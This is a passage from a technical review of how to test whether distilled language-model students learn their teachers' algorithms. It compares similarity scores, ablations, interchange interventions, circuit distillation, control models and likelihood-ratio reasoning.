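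Size explains some of this. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, and so half as many heads and MLPs. If the same total effect were spread over half as many components, the average effect per component would double. Accounting for this doubling leaves an unexplained factor of about 2.0 for GPT-2 and 1.3 for the other two pairs.

Haskins and Adams describe the students as less robust and warn that they may fail on unusual inputs. The ablations show that a student could be harder to prune or edit safely than its teacher. They don't test whether it fails on unusual inputs, because they remove heads, which doesn't happen in normal use.

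The head that helps produce the next number is L9H1 in the teacher and L4H1 in the student, the same pair that Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched on the year task. The two heads attend to the same parts of the prompt but contribute differently to the answer. Haskins and Adams examined which tokens each head's output promotes. The right next number was among the top five for the teacher's head in 87% of examples, and for the student's in 97%. The last number in the prompt was among the top five for the teacher's head in 59% of examples, but for the student's in only 4%. The teacher's head therefore often promotes repeating the last number as well as continuing the sequence, while the student's head promotes almost only continuing it.

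The similarity and intervention measures disagree even more clearly on the BERT pair. The activity of the teacher's last MLP and the student's last MLP had a cosine similarity of 0.928, where 1 means that the two patterns point in the same direction. Ablating the last MLP in each model reduced the teacher's logit difference by 77% but the student's by only 5%. Haskins and Adams interpret this as a sign that the two models use different algorithms. The result is good evidence that the models depend on different components, but testing whether they follow different steps would require measuring or changing specific intermediate quantities.

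### Heads that may have been copied

A student can resemble its teacher before any distillation if it starts with copies of the teacher's layers. Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention that DistilGPT-2 began with every other layer of GPT-2. Li, El Mesbahi and colleagues (2021), in *A Short Study on Compressing Decoder-Based Language Models*, report that DistilBERT began with copies of BERT's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11. If Hugging Face used the same recipe for DistilGPT-2, the student's layer 4 began as a copy of the teacher's layer 9, so its L4H1 began as a copy of L9H1. Distillation would then have kept the comparison head where it started.

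Haskins and Adams matched student heads to teacher heads by studying attention patterns, and their matches fit this recipe well. The last column below gives the teacher head that each student head would have started from.

| Role | Teacher's head | Student's matching head | Student's head would have started as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects numbers | L4H4 | L2H4 | L4H4 |
| Carries numbers to the last position | L7H11 | L3H11 | L7H11 |
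| Helps produce the next number | L9H1 | L4H1 | L9H1 |
| Attends to the previous token | L4H11 | L2H11 | L4H11 |
| Finds a name's earlier mention | L5H5 | L3H10 | L7H10, which has the same role |
| Copies the right name | L9H9 | L5H2 | L11H2, which has the same role |
| Detects repeated tokens in the name task | L0H1 | L0H5 | L0H5 |
| Detects repeated items in number sequences | L1H5 | none | layer 1 not copied |

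In four of the seven matches, the student head is where the recipe would have copied the matching teacher head. If training had assigned these roles to heads at random, each match would have had a 1 in 12 chance of keeping the same head number. Two more student heads would have started as copies of other teacher heads with the same role.

Haskins and Adams found a head that detects repeated items in layer 1 of both GPT-2 and BERT, but not in either student. They suggest that students discard this function because it isn't crucial. A simpler explanation is that both students started without the head, because layer 1 is not among the copied layers.

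On the year task, the student's L1H5 had nearly the same effect as the teacher's L1H5, which is unexpected because the student's head would have started as a copy of the teacher's L2H5. Training may have rebuilt the function in that head, or the student may have been initialized differently.

The starting layers also affect what we can conclude from Faumi and Sumanathilaka's interventions on the name task. They patched the seven student heads with the same layer and head numbers as parts of the teacher's circuit, which restored almost nothing. Under the recipe, only the two heads in layer 0 would have started as copies of the teacher heads with those numbers, so the result is weak evidence that the student lacks the circuit's parts. The 35.2% accuracy still shows that the student can't do the task.

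Li and colleagues also trained a six-layer model that could serve as a control. They initialized it with layers copied from GPT-2, then trained it on ordinary text without a teacher. Its perplexity on Wikipedia articles was 44.5, compared with 45.3 for DistilGPT-2. If its heads resembled GPT-2's as closely as DistilGPT-2's do, soft labels would explain little of DistilGPT-2's resemblance to GPT-2.

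### A single score for alignment

Comparing heads by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score that researchers can compute automatically:

1. Ablate each head and MLP in both models and record how far the logit difference falls. Divide each fall by the largest one in the same model. The result is the component's influence, I, which runs from 0 to 1. If ablation improves performance, the influence is 0.
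2. Match each teacher head to the student head with the most similar average activity, and do the same for MLPs. S is the cosine similarity of the matched pair. For MLPs, it is an average over the three main directions in which the activity varies. Several teacher components can share a match.
3. Average over all the matched pairs:

A = (1/|M|) Σ S(c_T, c_S) × (1 − |I_T(c_T) − I_S(c_S)|)

M is the set of matched pairs, and c_T and c_S are the teacher's and student's components in each pair. For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

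Haskins and Adams report the mean of the two models' logit differences and the gap between them. The two logit differences are therefore the mean plus half the gap and the mean minus half the gap.

| Models | Task | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Number sequences | 6.12 | 3.92 | 0.945 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Sequences of number words | 3.85 | −1.68 | 0.940 |
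| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 | Names | 3.16 | −0.54 | 0.918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its 4B student | Number sequences | 4.18 | 4.87 | 0.978 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT (not teacher and student) | Number sequences | 6.12 | −0.17 | 0.765 |

DistilGPT-2 has an alignment of 0.918 on a task where it prefers the wrong answer. Its logit difference is −0.54, which means the wrong name is about 1.7 times as likely as the right one. It also preferred the wrong name in a separate run on 100 examples (−0.29) and in Faumi and Sumanathilaka's measurement (−0.47). On sequences of number words, its logit difference is even worse, at −1.68 in the main experiment and −1.64 on 100 examples, but its alignment is higher, at 0.940.

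These scores look less impressive given that GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which were never teacher and student, score 0.765. That baseline comes from number sequences, and Haskins and Adams don't give one for names, but it suggests that only scores well above zero are informative.

Two features of the formula help explain the high scores. Influence is relative to the largest effect in the same model, so overall performance cancels out. A student whose components all had a tenth of their teacher's effect would have the same influence values. The formula also gives every pair equal weight, even though Haskins and Adams describe the score as influence-weighted. GPT-2 has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so completely different influence values for six components would lower the score by at most 6/156, or about 0.04. Ablating a typical GPT-2 component reduces the logit difference by only about 3%, so for most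 pairs the score mainly reflects how similar the two components' activity is.

The score also depends on the sample. For number sequences, the GPT-2 pair scored 0.945 on 384 examples but 0.865 on 100. That change is three times as large as the difference between the scores for number sequences and names. Other ways of matching components and scaling their influence gave scores from 0.81 to 0.95 on the same 100 examples, but the three teacher-student pairs always ranked in the same order.

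To validate the score, Haskins and Adams added random noise to the student's activity, and alignment fell to about 0.2. The score therefore responds to damage, but the test doesn't show that it can distinguish two working algorithms. They recommend using the score to choose between students with similar accuracy, which would at least avoid selecting a student that fails the task. Comparing networks that use the Clock algorithm with networks that use the Pizza algorithm would be a suitable test of this use, because they are equally accurate and their mechanisms differ in known ways.

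### Training a student on its teacher's mechanism

Instead of measuring the mechanism after distillation, researchers can make it part of the training. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, did this with interchange interventions. They ran the teacher and student on a sentence such as "I ate some ___", while replacing part of each model's activity with its activity on "The water ___ solid". If the teacher then predicted "pizza" and the student "salad", training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The added loss was

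L = Σ CE(S(x₂ with N ← N(x₁)), T(x₂ with Π(N) ← Π(N)(x₁))),

where S is the student, T the teacher, x₁ the source and x₂ the base. N is a part of the student, Π(N) is the corresponding part of the teacher, and CE is the cross-entropy between their predictions.

A six-layer student of BERT trained in this way reached a perplexity of 13.45, compared with 15.69 after standard distillation. Its average score on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, rose from 75.8 to 77.1. But Wu and colleagues reported only performance and didn't measure whether the student responded to new swaps as its teacher did, so the improvement might have come from extra training signals that had little effect on the student's algorithm.

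A more recent method, *OPMD* (2026), also selects internal information by its effects. It first connects a frozen teacher to a frozen student through small adapters, then adjusts them according to the predictions that the student's later layers produce. The student then learns from this combined model on text the student has written, and developers discard the teacher and adapters afterwards.

### Circuit distillation

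Wadhwa and colleagues used CKA as the training target in circuit distillation. Their teacher was Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on arithmetic because earlier work found that this strengthens its circuit for keeping track of objects. The students had 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the main task, the model reads where several objects are, such as keys in one box and a phone in another, and has to complete a sentence about what one of the boxes contains. Guessing would give 14% accuracy.

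CKA can compare two heads, but first someone has to decide which heads to pair. Wadhwa and colleagues ablate each head in the teacher's and student's circuits and pair heads with similar effects. They calculate both effects relative to the student's normal accuracy P:

distance = |(P − student's accuracy without its head) − (P − teacher's accuracy without its head)|.

P cancels out, so this rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models with similar accuracy, even though the heads can differ in importance. The 1B student normally scores 0.68 and the teacher 0.85. Removing a student head that does nothing leaves accuracy at 0.68, so its closest match is a teacher head whose removal lowers the teacher's accuracy by 17 points. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the pairing is a heuristic.

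The training loss is

L = L_task + λ Σ (1 − CKA of each pair), with λ = 0.5.

L_task is the ordinary loss on the teacher's answers, and CKA compares the heads' outputs at the last token. Training changes only the student's circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of its heads. The table gives the results for the 1B student. Circuit-only accuracy is the student's accuracy with all heads outside its circuit ablated.

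| Training | Accuracy | Circuit-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Teacher's answers, all parameters | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Teacher's soft labels, all parameters | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| CKA with paired heads, without the teacher's answers | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Teacher's answers and CKA with whole layers | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Teacher's answers and CKA with paired heads | 0.77 | 0.73 |
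| Teacher's answers and CKA with random pairs | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Training all the parameters in the ordinary way raised the student's accuracy by 7 points but the circuit's accuracy by only 1 point. Most of the improvement must therefore have depended on heads outside the circuit, and measuring only the full model's accuracy would not have shown this.

Adding CKA with paired heads gave the best accuracy. Its lead over ordinary training on the teacher's answers was statistically significant, but it beat soft labels by only one point, and Wadhwa and colleagues report no significance test for that difference. On a second task, which asks what a character in a story believes, the 1B student scored 0.64 with paired heads and 0.61 with soft labels.

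The random-pairing control tests whether any added similarity loss would have helped, for example by curbing overfitting. It used the same loss and the same teacher heads, but assigned each teacher head to a student head at random. Accuracy fell to 0.58, 10 points below the untrained student, so the choice of pairs matters. But a control that lowers accuracy is easy to beat. The whole-layer comparison, which doesn't pair heads, is a more demanding control, and it came within 3 points of the best result.

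### When the measure is the target

A high CKA score is weaker evidence that a student has learned its teacher's algorithm if the student was trained to increase that score, because training can raise it in ways unrelated to the algorithm. For example, a student head could copy its teacher's strongest pattern but lack a weaker but important feature, such as the carry in the earlier CKA example.

The accuracy of the student trained on CKA alone stayed at 0.68, the same as before training. On the task about beliefs, the same kind of training lowered accuracy from 0.55 to 0.52. Making the student's heads resemble a teacher's was not enough to improve accuracy on either task.

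Independent confirmation has to come from a measure that was not part of the loss. Wadhwa and colleagues made two such measurements on new prompts about boxes. For three pairs of heads that fetch the answer, they measured how much the student's head attended to the right object. They also used path patching to estimate how strongly each head affects the answer, then calculated the rank correlation between the effects of the student's heads and those of their partners in the teacher.

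| 1B student | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the right object | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of effects | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

The accuracy after ordinary training is for the student that updated all its parameters. Wadhwa and colleagues don't specify whether the other figures in that column come from this student or from the one that updated only its circuit heads and scored 0.73. Either way, the two kinds of training differ by only a few points in accuracy but by much more in every internal measure.

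The rise in CKA to 0.71 shows that the training met its target and that the effect carried over to new prompts. The effect was specific to the chosen pairs, since CKA with other teacher heads stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The attention result adds some support, although a head's attention largely determines its output, which training on CKA had already pushed towards the teacher's. Path patching is the better check because it measures effects on the answer.

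But the rank correlations come from only 34 pairs of heads. Rough 95% intervals run from 0.26 to 0.75 after training with paired heads and from −0.07 to 0.56 after ordinary training. These intervals overlap substantially, so confirming the increase would require testing more student models. The correlation also compares only how much each head matters, and two heads can matter equally while computing different things.

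*Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) also tests this approach. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, reads a hospital discharge summary, reasons in text and writes out diagnosis codes. One student, SmolLM3-3B, which is from a different model family, learned from the teacher's text. An added loss encouraged it to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher when choosing a code.

After training, Saha Roy searched again for the student's most influential heads and copied their activity into a run on another patient's summary. When the model had to choose between similar codes, the copied activity restored part of its original preference: 42% before training, 48% to 53% after ordinary distillation and 77% after the new method. The gain disappeared when the added loss used random positions in the text or unselected teacher heads. Saha Roy detected no difference in the students' scores on the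 coding task.

This check is only partly independent of the training, because the added loss also depended on how much the heads contributed directly to each choice, which is close to what the transplants measure. Three other measures of mechanism did not distinguish the methods. In a test that Saha Roy had specified in advance, the new method did not make the student's decisions depend more on the evidence in the summary. A second student, Qwen3-4B, gained only about 3 percentage points on the transplant test.

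Saha Roy does not claim that the student learned its teacher's algorithm. The teacher itself was not good at coding summaries, scoring 0.168 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The transplants show that a few heads now account for more of the student's decision, which may make the decision easier to inspect even if it is wrong.

### The results side by side

The similarity scores in the table below are not comparable across rows, because CKA, cosine similarity and the alignment score have different baselines. The alignment score also includes some information from ablations. The interventions identify components that affect the answer, but none of them swaps a named intermediate quantity, such as a carry, and checks whether the model then gives the answer that a written algorithm predicts.

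| Student and task | Task performance | Similarity to the teacher | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2, names | 35.2%; teacher 94.8% | Mean CKA 0.921 by depth, 0.752 by layer number; alignment 0.918 | Patching seven heads restores almost nothing, but they may be the wrong heads |
| DistilGPT-2, years | 87.3%; teacher 94.0% | Same CKA as for names | Restoring one early head recovers about half the lost probability, slightly less than in the teacher |
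| DistilGPT-2, number sequences | Logit difference 3.92; teacher 6.12 | Alignment 0.945 | Ablating the number-detecting head costs 88%; teacher 33% |
| DistilBERT, number sequences | Logit difference −0.17; teacher 0.72 | Last MLP: cosine similarity 0.928 | Ablating the last MLP costs 5%; teacher 77% |
| Llama 1B, boxes, ordinary training | 0.75; teacher 0.85 | CKA of paired heads 0.41 | Rank correlation of effects 0.27 |
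| Llama 1B, boxes, training with paired heads | 0.77; teacher 0.85 | CKA of paired heads 0.71, but this was the training target | Rank correlation of effects 0.55 |
| SmolLM3-3B, diagnosis codes, attention training | No difference from ordinary distillation detected | Attention was the training target | Transplanted heads restore 77% of the choice; 48% to 53% after ordinary distillation |

The DistilBERT row combines two samples. The logit differences come from 384 examples, while the MLP results come from a study of 100 examples in which DistilBERT's average logit difference was positive, at 0.49. Changing the sample reversed the model's average preference, so the MLP result is better evidence that the models rely differently on one component than that they succeed at the task in two different ways.

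## How a study should weigh the measures

Accuracy, similarity and interventions can give conflicting results for the same student because they test different claims about it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends that every important claim about an AI system have its own evidence, and that assessors not let an average hide a serious weakness. Suppose a student has a clean accuracy of 0.99, a CKA of 0.98 with its teacher, and an interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.10, the score it would get if the swaps had no effect. The average, 0.69, hides the low IIA, which is the only one of the three results that suggests the student doesn't use the proposed algorithm.

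### Matching evidence to claims

In this table, evidence is necessary if a study can't support the claim without it.

| Claim | Necessary | Supporting | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student scores as well as the teacher | Clean accuracy of both models | Similar results from several training runs | Fidelity, similarity and interventions |
| The student computes the same function | Fidelity across the whole domain, including the teacher's mistakes | Equal accuracy (unequal accuracy refutes the claim) | Similarity and interventions |
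| The student uses some algorithm | Clean accuracy, right answers to changed inputs, and interventions on the algorithm's intermediate quantities | Right answers to longer inputs | Fidelity and, very nearly, similarity |
| The student uses the teacher's algorithm | All the evidence for "some algorithm", plus the same interventions on the teacher | Similarity, and shared patterns of confidence | Similarity between parts that the algorithm doesn't use |

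Similarity to the teacher can support the claim that the student uses the teacher's algorithm, but it is little evidence that the student uses an algorithm at all unless the researcher also knows that the teacher uses one. If there is a 50% chance that the teacher uses an algorithm, then even proof that the two models work in the same way leaves a 50% chance that both rely on heuristics or memory. Low similarity is also little evidence that the student lacks an algorithm, since it may have found a different correct one.

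Many developers distil from a teacher whose internals they can't inspect. They can still find out whether their student uses an algorithm, because the necessary tests involve only the student, but they can't establish that the teacher uses the same one.

Each claim also applies only to the task tested. Faumi and Sumanathilaka report that one circuit in DistilGPT-2 collapsed during distillation while another survived in compressed form, so a result on one task does not reliably predict the result on another.

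### Three proposals for evaluating students

Researchers have made three proposals for what to report or use besides accuracy, and each suits a different claim.

Habibi and colleagues want benchmarks to require mechanism certification as well as accuracy, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. One example of certification is their test of whether a model uses the database schema. They argue partly that cleaning up test data isn't a dependable alternative, because methods for detecting leaked test questions often disagree. Certification would support the claim that a student uses some algorithm, but only on tasks with one intended method. The main obstacle is calibrating the test, since their model without schema training often passed it.

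Haskins and Adams suggest reporting the average drop in performance from ablating one component. They also recommend their alignment score as an extra signal for choosing between students with similar accuracy, reasoning that the student that works less like the teacher has probably taken more shortcuts. That is sensible if the teacher has no shortcuts. But if the teacher adds with a bag of heuristics, the score will be higher for a student that copied the heuristics than for one that learned to carry. Developers should therefore test the teacher's mechanism before using alignment to rank its students.

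Wang proposes that every distillation paper include a short Distillation Loss Statement, which records what the student lost and whether the loss matters for the intended use. The example below fills in the template's eight items for an invented student that adds two prices in a shop's app, each a whole number of pounds from 10 to 99.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Adding two prices that the app reads from photographed labels |
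| Primary metric | Share of sums that are right |
| Other critical abilities | Carrying, and declining to answer when a label is unreadable |
| Preservation targets | The correct totals, and the teacher's refusals |
| Stress tests | Sums that require carrying, and smudged labels |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | The student declines 60% of unreadable labels and the teacher 90%; nobody tested prices above £99 |
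| Accepted losses or intended differences | The student corrects some of the teacher's wrong totals |
| Implication for use | Staff must check smudged labels, and the app must reject prices above £99 |

The row on intended differences matters because disagreement with a teacher is sometimes an improvement. Wang sets no universal threshold for an acceptable loss, since a gap that is harmless in a toy classifier could be dangerous in a medical assistant. He accepts that measuring losses can take a lot of resources, that developers can observe only the outputs of some teachers, and that a narrow, low-risk use may need only a brief statement. His proposal doesn't require looking inside the student. A study could combine it with either of the other two proposals, and a study that makes no claim about mechanism might need nothing else.

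### When behaviour is enough

A user may reasonably object that how the student works doesn't matter if it always gives the right answer. The shop could test all 8,100 sums. If the student gets them all right, an intervention study would add work without changing the shop's decision to use it.

The objection holds when three conditions are met. The tests must cover every input that will occur in use, or the sample must represent those inputs so well that the remaining errors are rare and minor. The inputs must not change later. And nobody must depend on the student's internals, as they would if they planned to prune it, edit it or monitor its activity. When the evidence leaves several possibilities open, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action would be justified under each of them. For the shop, the same action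 would be justified whether the student uses the school algorithm or a lookup table.

For most language tasks, at least one condition fails. Nobody can test every request, and users soon make requests unlike those in the test. Knowing the mechanism can then help predict where a model will go wrong. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five tasks for which researchers had already located some of the important internal variables. One task is to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits.

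To predict whether the model had answered a new question correctly, Huang and colleagues copied the activity carrying those variables from its run on that question into runs on questions it was known to answer correctly. If the model then repeated its answer to the new question, they predicted that the answer was right. On familiar kinds of question, this worked about as well as relying on the model's own confidence, and it worked better on altered questions, such as those with prices in lira instead of dollars. On average, the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one, which is the standard measure of such predictions, was 13.84% higher than with earlier methods.

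This result gives a practical reason to value interventions, because they predicted failures on altered questions better than behaviour on familiar questions did. However, the models tested were not distilled students, and the method works only after someone has found the mechanism.

### An order for the tests

A study that claims its student uses an algorithm could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the domain, the algorithm's steps and the result that will count as a pass on each test.
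2. Measure clean accuracy. If it is poor, the student can't do the task reliably, and the other tests can only help explain why.
3. Change the inputs in ways for which the algorithm and the likely shortcuts predict different answers.
4. Look for the algorithm's intermediate quantities in the student. If researchers have already found them in the teacher, similarity scores can suggest which layers to try first.
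5. Swap those quantities between runs and check whether the answers change as the algorithm predicts. Then ablate them and check that the student needs them.
6. Repeat the successful interventions on inputs that played no part in choosing the location or fitting the map.

To claim that the student uses its teacher's algorithm, researchers must run the last two steps on the teacher as well.

A study should measure clean accuracy first, because this takes little work and a low score can make further tests unnecessary. The accuracy must be clean because soft labels can carry answers that the teacher memorised. Similarity should only guide the search, where a misleading score wastes some time but doesn't lead to a false conclusion.

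Researchers need to fix the algorithm and thresholds in advance because a search for mechanisms offers many chances to succeed by luck. If each possible location in a model has a 5% chance of passing falsely, trying 20 independent locations gives a 64% chance of at least one false pass. Flexible maps add to the problem because they can match almost any network to almost any algorithm if they are free enough. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that psychology and the social sciences adopted preregistration, the public recording of hypotheses and methods before a study, after questionable practices had produced many false positives. Saha Roy's test of whether a student relied on the evidence in a hospital summary came out negative, a result that would have been easy to leave out if the test had not been specified in advance.

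The thresholds should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and what the alternatives are. They should also be based on how control models score, since an IIA of 70% is good evidence of learning the algorithm if students that only memorised score 15%, but little evidence if they score 68%.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) is about AI systems that do science, but its rule for reporting claims also suits distillation studies. A paper should state the level of its claim, the evidence for it, and why that evidence does not yet justify a stronger claim. For instance, a study might report that its student computes a carry and uses it, but that nobody has tested the teacher.

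### Controls

Each control shows what a measure would report if one particular explanation were true.

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An untrained model with the same architecture | Whether the method finds an algorithm where there is none |
| A student that has only memorised | Whether memory alone can pass |
| A student that uses the algorithm | Whether the test can detect the algorithm when it is present |
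| A model trained without the teacher | Whether the resemblance comes from distillation |
| Mismatched components | Whether the result is specific to the proposed parts |
| Several random seeds | Whether the result is typical of the training method |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to human emotions, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons. The paper reports a similar result in a BERT model with random weights. A simple probe could use the model's activity on 300 sentences from film reviews to tell positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. Random weights still pass on information about which words are in a sentence, so a probe can succeed even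 though the model has learned nothing.

Correcting for multiple comparisons removes some of these false findings. It doesn't remove effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network, so a study needs to compare the trained model with an untrained one as well as with chance. *Position* (2026) recommends this too, and adds that researchers should treat an interpretation as a hypothesis that predicts when the model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that. Weaker versions of the untrained control, such as randomising a single block of layers or using a half-trained copy, help show which part of the training produced an effect.

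Comparing a student with a model trained without the teacher can show that distillation explains little of the student's resemblance to the teacher. In one experiment in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, students gave the same label as their teacher to 84.9% of test images. Control models with the same starting weights, trained on the same images in a different order, agreed with the teacher on 84.7%. The difference was statistically significant for this teacher but too small to matter. When the teacher had trained on altered versions of the images, agreement was 86.4% for the students and 80.4% for the controls, so distillation made a real difference. Under the paper's criterion, knowledge has transferred only if students beat two kinds of control on most of the similarity measures.

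It also shows why one training run isn't enough. Three teachers trained to classify pictures of house numbers differed only in their random seeds, and all had about 95% test accuracy. Ten students learned from each teacher in each setting. One teacher's students resembled it more than the controls did on most measures, but another teacher's students showed no significant effect when the soft labels had 10% or 50% of the weight in the loss. A researcher who had trained only one teacher could have reached either conclusion.

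Comparisons with mismatched components are informative only if those components are plausible alternatives. Wadhwa and colleagues compared the circuits in their language models with random circuits of the same size, which got only 1% to 4% of answers right, a score that almost any working part of the model would beat. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* uses a harder comparison. Its researchers split the activity of Pythia models into many learned features and labelled each feature with the next word that was most over-represented, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. If the label describes what the feature does, removing the feature should harm predictions of that word more than other predictions. Removal had this effect for 45% of 405 strongly labelled features, compared with 0.5% of control features that were active about as often and as strongly.

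The labels were informative, but fewer than half passed the intervention test, even though the labelling method had correctly rejected all 16 false features the researchers gave it. A measure that rejects every false example it is given may still accept many claims that a direct test doesn't support.

The intervention itself could have caused some of those failures, so the researchers also built directions that ought to affect a chosen word. The test detected 90% of these in the smaller model. In the larger one, removing the directions often had the wrong effect, so the researchers could not show that the test worked. A failure there doesn't show that a feature lacks its supposed role. Similarly, a student's failure on an interchange test is evidence against an algorithm only if a model that uses the algorithm passes. Small networks whose algorithms researchers have worked out, such as those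 for modular addition, can serve as this control.

### Why one memorising control may not be enough

A study of how language models learn verbs shows how a memorising control can mislead. Jasper Jian and Christopher Manning had examined which words GPT-2 predicted after verbs such as "give", "sell", "go" and "walk" at successive stages of training. GPT-2's predictions began to differ between verbs of giving and verbs of motion about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs within each class. A simple model that only counted words showed the opposite order. Jian and Manning concluded that GPT-2 learns abstract classes first.

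Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, found that a pure memoriser can produce either order. Their memoriser keeps a separate record for each verb and shares nothing between them. After it has seen n words following a verb, it estimates the probability of a word as

P(word) = (times seen + k) / (n + kV),

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and k controls how cautiously it learns. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, seeing a word once raises its estimated probability to 9.2% if k is 0.01, but to only 0.2% if k is 1. Houghton and Kapatsinski ran simulations with 108 combinations of settings for the artificial verbs, repeating each 50 times.

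| k | Classes appear to come first | Individual verbs appear to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 98.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.3% | 40.6% |
| 1 | 70.3% | 17.0% |

In the remaining runs, the two appeared together or at least one never appeared.

Individual verbs count as learned when the average difference between them passes a fixed size, which takes a cautious learner a long time. Classes count as learned when verbs differ more from verbs in the other class than from verbs in their own, however small both differences are. Caution therefore delays the sign of verb learning much more than the sign of class learning, even though the memoriser has no representation of classes at any setting.

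The simulations show that the original control ruled out only one kind of memoriser. They used artificial verbs and don't show that GPT-2 lacks abstract classes. A study of a distilled student should include memorising controls trained at different temperatures, with different amounts of weight decay and for different lengths of time. If any of these controls shows the supposed sign of an algorithm, that sign is not good evidence that the student has learned one.

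### Interpreting combinations of results

In this table, "high" means clearly above the memorising and untrained controls, except for similarity, where it means above models trained without the teacher. "Either" means the result makes little difference to the interpretation.

| Clean accuracy | Changed inputs | Interventions | Similarity | Likely interpretation | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
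| High | High | High | High | The student uses the algorithm, and the teacher may use it too | Run the same interventions on the teacher |
| High | High | High | Low | The student uses the algorithm, but may represent it differently or have a teacher that works another way | Test both models for each candidate algorithm |
| High | High | Low | Either | The student uses another algorithm or a large table, or the test missed the right location | Run the test on a model that does use the algorithm, then try other algorithms |
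| High | Low | Low | Either | The student uses a shortcut | Check whether the teacher makes the same mistakes |
| High | Low | High | Either | The algorithm works on only part of the domain, or the map has produced a false match | Repeat the interventions on the inputs it gets wrong, and ablate the supposed quantity |
| Low | Low | High | Either | Memorised answers are masking an algorithm, or the match is false | Remove everything outside the proposed circuit, and try the same map on an untrained model |
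| Low | Low | Low | High | The student has copied activity that isn't enough for the task, or the teacher can't do the task either | Measure the teacher's clean accuracy |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | There is no sign that the student has learned the task | Check the training, then try easier questions |

Low clean accuracy combined with high held-out accuracy suggests leakage. The study should then distil another student from a teacher that never trained on the held-out questions.

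### Combining the evidence

A result's likelihood ratio is its probability under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Observing the result multiplies the odds between the two explanations by this ratio. Suppose that, in an invented task, a student is equally likely to have learned the algorithm or to have memorised its training data. The pass rates below are also invented.

| Test | Algorithmic students that pass | Memorising students that pass | Likelihood ratio | Probability of an algorithm after a pass |
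|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out questions | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 52% |
| Clean questions | 99% | 2% | 49.5 | 98% |

Most memorising students pass the held-out test because the teacher's soft labels leak answers, so a pass barely raises the odds that a student has learned the algorithm. A pass on the clean test raises those odds about fiftyfold, even though algorithmic students do equally well on both tests.

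But a ratio compares only two explanations. Suppose a third kind of student uses a shortcut, and all three kinds are equally likely at the start.

| | Algorithm | Shortcut | Memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the clean test | 99% | 95% | 2% |
| Probability after that pass | 50.5% | 48.5% | 1.0% |
| Then also passes with changed inputs | 98% | 4% | 4% |
| Probability after both passes | 96.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |

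The clean test almost rules out memorisation but doesn't distinguish the algorithm from the shortcut, so nearly all the evidence for telling them apart comes from the changed inputs. Neither test shows which correct algorithm the student uses.

It is tempting to multiply the ratios from every test, but that is valid only if the results are independent among students of the same kind. For two results A and B, the correct calculation is

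combined ratio = P(A | algorithm) / P(A | memorised) × P(B | A, algorithm) / P(B | A, memorised).

Giving the student a second clean test much like the first would probably add little evidence. The few memorising students that passed the first test probably did so for a reason that would help them again, such as near-copies of the questions in their training data. If 80% of them pass the second test, along with 99.5% of the algorithmic students that passed the first, the second ratio is only 1.24. The combined ratio is then about 62, not the 2,450 or so that comes from multiplying 49.5 by itself.

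Measures of a model's internals overlap in the same way. CKA and the alignment score both depend on how similar the two models' activity is, so a high value on one makes a high value on the other more likely, regardless of what the student has learned. Two tests provide more evidence together when they would fail for different reasons, as a test on changed inputs and an interchange intervention usually would.

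In a real study, the pass rates have to come from control students. The 76% and 59% that Habibi and colleagues report can't be used as these rates because they are shares of prompts passed by one model of each kind, not shares of models. Having few controls also limits the strength of the evidence. If none of ten memorising students passes the clean test, their true pass rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, and the likelihood ratio could be as low as 4. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 memorising students, with none passing. Training that many is practical for small networks that add numbers, but rarely for language models, so studies of large students should give a range for the ratio instead of a single figure.
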